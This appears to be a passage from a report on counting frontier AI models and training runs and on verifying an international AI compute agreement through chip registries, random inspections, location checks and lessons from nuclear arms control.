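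Developers know these proportions and have begun to publish a few. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety work and about 12% for research done by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much went to final training runs.

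For large developers, the ceiling is little help in estimating the size of any one run. All the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. At Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of that size would cost $120 million to $240 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An extra run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have added 1% to 2% to that spending, too little for an outsider to notice.

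### Counting models

A count of AI models depends on whether a model built from another counts separately. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 started from V3. The group's list of 33 models is less strict and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the three entries share one large training run.

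To compile the list, Epoch AI reviewed releases from seven companies with enough hardware for large training runs, then searched leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could not be sure. As noted earlier, the overlap between public lists like these is a poor guide to what they miss.

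Coverage also falls with size. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met the criteria for the database of notable models it uses for forecasts.

**Notices to regulators** could provide better counts because they come from the companies that know the true figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Providers must notify the European Commission's AI Office of such models without delay, and the Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness. But the Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the market, so a company may not have to report a model it uses only internally.

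There are far fewer companies than models. The drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

**Names and numbers** attached to models are easier to find than official notices, but few of them work like the serial numbers on hardware.

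| Clue | What it can single out | Problem for a count |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of a downloadable model | One exact file | Every modified copy has a different fingerprint |
| Dated name in a company's programming interface | One version offered to customers | Several versions can come from one run |
| Job number in a company's training software | One computing job | Tests and restarts get numbers too |
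| Anonymous name on a leaderboard | Nothing reliably | One model can appear under several names |
| Code name in an app or a leak | Nothing reliably | It may refer to a project or an unfinished plan |
| Version number | A product | Marketers choose it |

Job numbers are the closest equivalent to factory serial numbers. Slurm, a program that many computing centres use to schedule work, numbers jobs in order. An analyst with a few job numbers from leaked logs could estimate how many jobs a cluster had run, but would need to know the typical number of jobs per model to estimate how many models it had trained. No public estimate of the number of AI models appears to use this method.

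Anonymous leaderboard entries show that a developer is testing something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. An observer who counted each variant as a separate large training run would have overcounted badly, since developers can produce many variants from one base model with little additional compute.

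Version numbers are no help at all. OpenAI went from o1 to o3 without an o2, and released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5.

**Developers' own charts** have revealed some unreleased models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a graph of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that the graph shows three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. A similar graph that OpenAI published two weeks earlier shows one unreleased model from November.

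That makes four unreleased models at two companies, but there could be fewer separate large runs. Nesov suspects that both companies keep training existing models, in which case two points on a graph may be earlier and later versions of the same model. There could also be more unreleased models, because each company chose which ones to show.

### How much developers disclose

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the descriptions, code and papers of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of training hardware. Of 3,876 models, they found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 and no sign of any hardware for at least 40%. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, which users cannot download.

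Missing information is not always a sign of secrecy, since developers of small models may simply not mention their chips. But some large developers omit details that matter. DeepSeek has not disclosed any use of Huawei's Ascend chips for training in its model descriptions or technical reports, although press reports say it has used them. An analyst who doesn't know the type of chip cannot choose the right peak speed for the hardware formula.

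Developers disclose least about the models of most interest. Ritchie (2026) found in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models in a dataset based on Epoch AI's work had no compute estimate, and that existing estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to 30. Developers had not directly reported figures for any of the leading models in her timeline, and almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. She points out that companies already know these numbers because they need them for regulators.

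### Forecasts of large models

Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how many models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives 90% intervals, while Epoch AI gives low and high scenarios.

| By the end of | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | – |
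| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

The same forecasting model gives a count of 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. This is a weak test, because the forecasters had already set the size of 2024's largest model to match Epoch AI's data.

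The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP are harder to check because eight entries on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have no compute estimate. Only two models on the list have estimates that high, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These three would just reach the bottom of the forecast of 3 to 11 models for the end of 2025, but some of the eight may also qualify.

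McCandlish's statement suggests that the forecasts for 2026 may be too high. Both were based on the assumption that spending on hardware would keep producing larger runs, but Anthropic improved most of its models without passing 10²⁶ FLOP. If other developers did the same, the true number could be well below 24. Epoch AI's forecast excludes models that developers never reveal, so even an accurate forecast would not give the number of unreleased models.

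## Using estimates to verify an agreement

Analysts who study undisclosed chips usually get no help from the owner. An international agreement on AI could change this by requiring owners to declare every chip by serial number. The verifier would collect these declarations, check a random sample of the listed chips, estimate how many chips were not listed, and decide when that estimate justified an inspection.

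### Declaring chips and checking a sample

A detailed declaration is harder to fake than a single total. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of Russian missiles. If Russia reported only its total number of missiles, the United States would have to know about many bases to show that the figure was false. If it reported the number at each base, one inspection could expose a lie. Details can also contradict each other. Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

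The verifier could also compare declared serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. If Nvidia had sold a chip that nobody declared, the verifier would then know which chip to look for, instead of having only an estimate of how many were missing. But this depends on every manufacturer opening its records, which normally name only the first buyer.

To check the declaration, the verifier picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks the owner to produce those chips at short notice. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector would compare each chip's serial number with the list to confirm that the owner still has it, then read any record of the chip's past activity and look for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove sensitive parts, such as storage drives, and send the servers to a neutral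 site.

Call a chip bad if it is missing, fake or has done something the agreement prohibits. If a share d of the declared chips are bad, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − d), or roughly 3/d

This is the formula used earlier for dummy servers, solved for the number of tests. The verifier must inspect about 300 chips if 1% are bad, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are bad.

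The significance of a clean result depends on the size of the stock. If 300 chips sampled from a stock of 1,000 were all good, the stock would probably contain fewer than ten bad ones. With the same result from a stock of 10 million, up to 100,000 could still be bad, enough for a very large cluster.

Inspectors can find missing chips by picking entries from the list and looking for those chips at the site. To find undeclared chips at a declared site, they must also pick chips from the racks and look for their numbers on the list, because the first check can't reveal extra chips. They should read each chip's signed digital certificate as well as its label, because owners can move labels between chips.

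### Shavit's formula

The presence of a chip does not show what its owner has used it for. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software save, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full account of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and would have to show which run had produced each fingerprint. A fingerprint from a prohibited run on a single chip could expose the whole run.

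The formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − H/(a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))) × M/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run | 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at 16-bit precision) |
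| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| C | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

Dividing H by a gives 1.47 million chip-days, so a 30-day run needs about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of the stock. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip saves an average of three snapshots in 30 days and has a 95% chance of saving at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.47% chance (0.49% × 95%) of holding evidence of the run. The rest of the formula is the ordinary sampling calculation, which gives a sample of 493 chips a month, or about 6,000 a year.

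Shavit gives the number of inspections per year for runs and stocks of different sizes:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Stock of 1,000 chips | Stock of 100,000 | Stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

The dashes mark stocks too small to complete the run within a year. Smaller runs take more inspections to catch because they use a smaller share of the chips.

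The number of inspections needed depends on the computing power of the whole stock, not the number of chips in it. Shavit also considers a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is 30 million H100e, about what the world would have at the end of 2026 if sales had continued at the 2025 rate. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in that stock would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

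Shavit overestimates the number of inspections needed by assuming that chips always run at full speed. At 40% of peak, the same run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and the verifier could inspect 60% fewer chips. Training at 8-bit precision could offset much of this reduction, however. The formula also covers only runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first H operations is not evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To catch runs only slightly above the limit, a verifier would need a much smaller H.

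Slowing the run down would not help a cheat much. A run spread over 300 days needs a tenth as many chips as a 30-day run, but the verifier can take ten monthly samples instead of one. By Shavit's calculation, the chance of avoiding detection rises by less than 5%. Splitting the run among several companies works better if the verifier audits only one of them, so Shavit suggests sampling all owners' chips as a single pool.

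The scheme depends above all on chips that keep activity logs the owner cannot switch off or forge. It also needs a reliable way to check a developer's account of a training run. Shavit leaves this problem open, and researchers have already found ways to fool earlier methods. The chip's software cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption, and the 90% chance would apply only to the rest.

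Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit wrote in 2023 that buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and they have bought millions more since. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed secure chip designs and checks on developers' accounts of their training runs among unsolved research problems.

### The limit on what a sample can show

Finally, Shavit's formula requires a complete list of chips. If an owner declares 10 million chips and hides another 100,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

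Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that countries declared, and Iraq came close to making a weapon in secret facilities. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. According to Baker, the IAEA does not certify that a country has no undeclared facilities unless the country has accepted this protocol.

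For AI chips, an outside estimate has to fill the gap, and the width of its range determines how large a violation it can rule out. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million, counted the same way, it could have 2 million more hidden and its true total would still fall within that range. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2 million H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a month.

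Proposed limits on training runs are lower than that. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre. The table applies Shavit's formula to the 20.2 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that hidden chips run at 40% of their peak.

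| Proposal | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Declared chips to inspect per year | Hidden H100s that could reach the limit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 150,000 | 800 |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 1,500 | 79,000 |

With enough inspectors, sampling could enforce even the strictest of these limits on declared chips, but outside estimates could not enforce any of them on hidden chips. As calculated earlier, a hidden stock would have to reach about 4.2 million H100e before the world residual reliably revealed it, which is more than 50 times what a cheat would need to break the loosest limit. If manufacturers' records made the residual ten times as precise, the figure would fall to 420,000, still too high to enforce even the loosest limit. The verifier would have to find smaller hidden stocks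 by other means, such as satellite images, informants and intelligence.

Restrictions on AI research would be even harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

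### What an alarm proves

An estimate can justify sending inspectors without proving that anyone has broken the agreement. Suppose that 10% of countries cheat, and that the estimate flags 70% of cheating countries and 10% of honest ones. Of 1,000 reviews, 100 would be of cheating countries, and 70 of those would result in a flag. The 900 reviews of honest countries would result in another 90. Only 70 of the 160 flags, or 44%, would be correct.

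The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 1% of countries cheat, the share is 7%. A second source with the same error rates, such as employee reports, would raise the 44% to 84% if it also pointed to cheating and its errors were independent of the first source's.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger gap between the estimated and declared stocks before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more cheats. The next table uses the standard error of 1.3 million H100e calculated earlier for the world residual. It assumes the gap averages zero for honest countries and that each cheat hides 2.35 million H100e, the amount that produces the 70% in the example.

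| Gap that triggers an inspection (H100e) | Honest countries flagged | Cheats flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 1.7 million | 10% | 70% | 44% |
| 2.1 million | 5% | 56% | 56% |
| 3.0 million | 1% | 30% | 77% |

The choice among these triggers depends on whether a missed violation would do more harm than an unnecessary inspection. Governments will disagree about that, and those more worried about a rival's secret project than about spying will want a lower trigger.

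If the parties write a threshold into the agreement, they avoid arguing over every case, but a cheater can plan to stay just below it. The threshold may also be wrong. Baker notes that critics of the IAEA's 8-kilogram standard for plutonium think an eighth to a half of that amount would be enough for a bomb.

Verifiers may also hesitate to act on an alarm. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, and the country has no right to refuse. Scher writes that nobody has ever used this power. Requesting such an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which is awkward when the alarm is probably false. US and Russian missile treaties instead gave each side a quota of between 10 and 28 inspections a year. With a quota, a verifier can follow up a weak alarm without having to justify the inspection.

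If the verifier explains exactly how it estimates undeclared chips, a cheat can avoid the evidence it uses, for example by buying through a company the verifier does not watch. Shavit points out that the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret, and that lying is riskier for developers who must submit their records before learning how the verifier will test them.

Other countries have little reason to trust an accusation based on a secret method, especially one from a rival's intelligence agency. Baker suggests this is why IAEA inspections are useful even when an intelligence agency already knows about a site. A verifier could therefore use secret methods to decide where to look, and rely on what inspectors find as evidence. Random sampling needs much less secrecy, because the verifier can publish the whole procedure as long as the owner can't predict which chips it will pick.

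### Proposals for registries and inspections

The main proposals for an AI agreement share many measures. The table shows which of four measures appear in six proposals from 2025, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The only proposal not already mentioned is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues. A challenge inspection is an inspection of a suspected site that a verifier can demand at short notice.

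| Proposal | Registry of chip locations | Tracking from the factory | Challenge inspections | Search for hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

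Two of the six include no way to find hidden chips, so they rely on tracking, which cannot cover chips that are already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips, but they recommend research on the other parts of the problem, where progress may be easier.

The draft treaty is the only one of the six that would gather chips into monitored facilities. This would make checks on declared chips much simpler, because inspectors could watch a few sites continuously instead of sampling chips all over a country. They could also cut the power to a whole site if they could not establish what it was being used for. However, gathering chips this way would intrude much more on their owners.

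Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to keep a registry accurate. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could start immediately, but it requires access to the buildings. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations, which would be less intrusive but would probably need better protection against tampering.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. Three of them use technology: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are the human sources described earlier, such as whistleblowers. Only the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers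 make much more progress.

In 2026, Scher suggested that inspections use international search warrants, approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. This could prevent both lax enforcement by a country's own police and abuse by foreign inspectors. Scher also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US programme that pays 10% to 30% of the fines collected in securities cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could protect people who report on their own government by offering them and their families asylum.

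### Chip-location checks

No international registry of AI chips exists, but the United States is considering rules that would create part of one. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also pressed him on how many chips were involved, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

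The main bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by US-based companies that they can account for all their chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

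In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine near the server answer instead.

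*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

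Opponents have also warned of "kill switches" that could disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the bill forbids them. But the clause it cites only says that the bill may not be read as requiring kill switches, so it does not ban them.

The bill may also produce weaker checks than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department require either audits or pings. The audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips into place beforehand. The department would have a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms.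 Negotiators were still considering chip-security measures for that bill in November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that the company would require tracking for certain foreign customers.

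If enough chips report their locations, a verifier will have a much better list of declared chips to sample. Location checks will also show when a registered chip is not reporting, although it may just be broken or still in its box. The checks will miss older chips whose owners do not install the necessary software, and a US law cannot make Huawei adopt location checks.

### Precedents from nuclear arms control

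The closest precedents for a registry of serial numbers are START I and New START, treaties that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were and kept the information up to date. Missiles had serial numbers or other unique identifiers so that neither side could secretly replace one with a substitute. Inspectors visited declared bases, mostly to count and measure, while satellites and spies looked for undeclared weapons.

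Baker found no known major failure in these treaties' verification systems, or in the similar system for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. There were only a few known attempts at serious violations, and the other side detected all of them. This record is encouraging but incomplete, since it leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. Verification also depended on continued access. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

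Chips would be harder to track than missiles. Each side had hundreds or thousands of missiles, mostly at military bases, but millions of AI chips are in private data centres around the world, and owners resell them. The IAEA's records of reactor fuel are a closer match for chips in one respect, because the agency uses serial numbers to track individual fuel assemblies in civilian power plants.

South Africa provides a precedent for checking whether a declaration is complete. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material. In 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. IAEA inspectors had to establish whether it had kept back any highly enriched uranium. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and found that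 the declared amount was consistent with their estimate.

The calculation resembles the residual for AI chips, but the IAEA inspectors had the plant's records, could question the people who had run it, and were dealing with a government that wanted to prove it had disarmed. Without that cooperation, they would have had to estimate the plant's output from outside, with a much wider margin of error.
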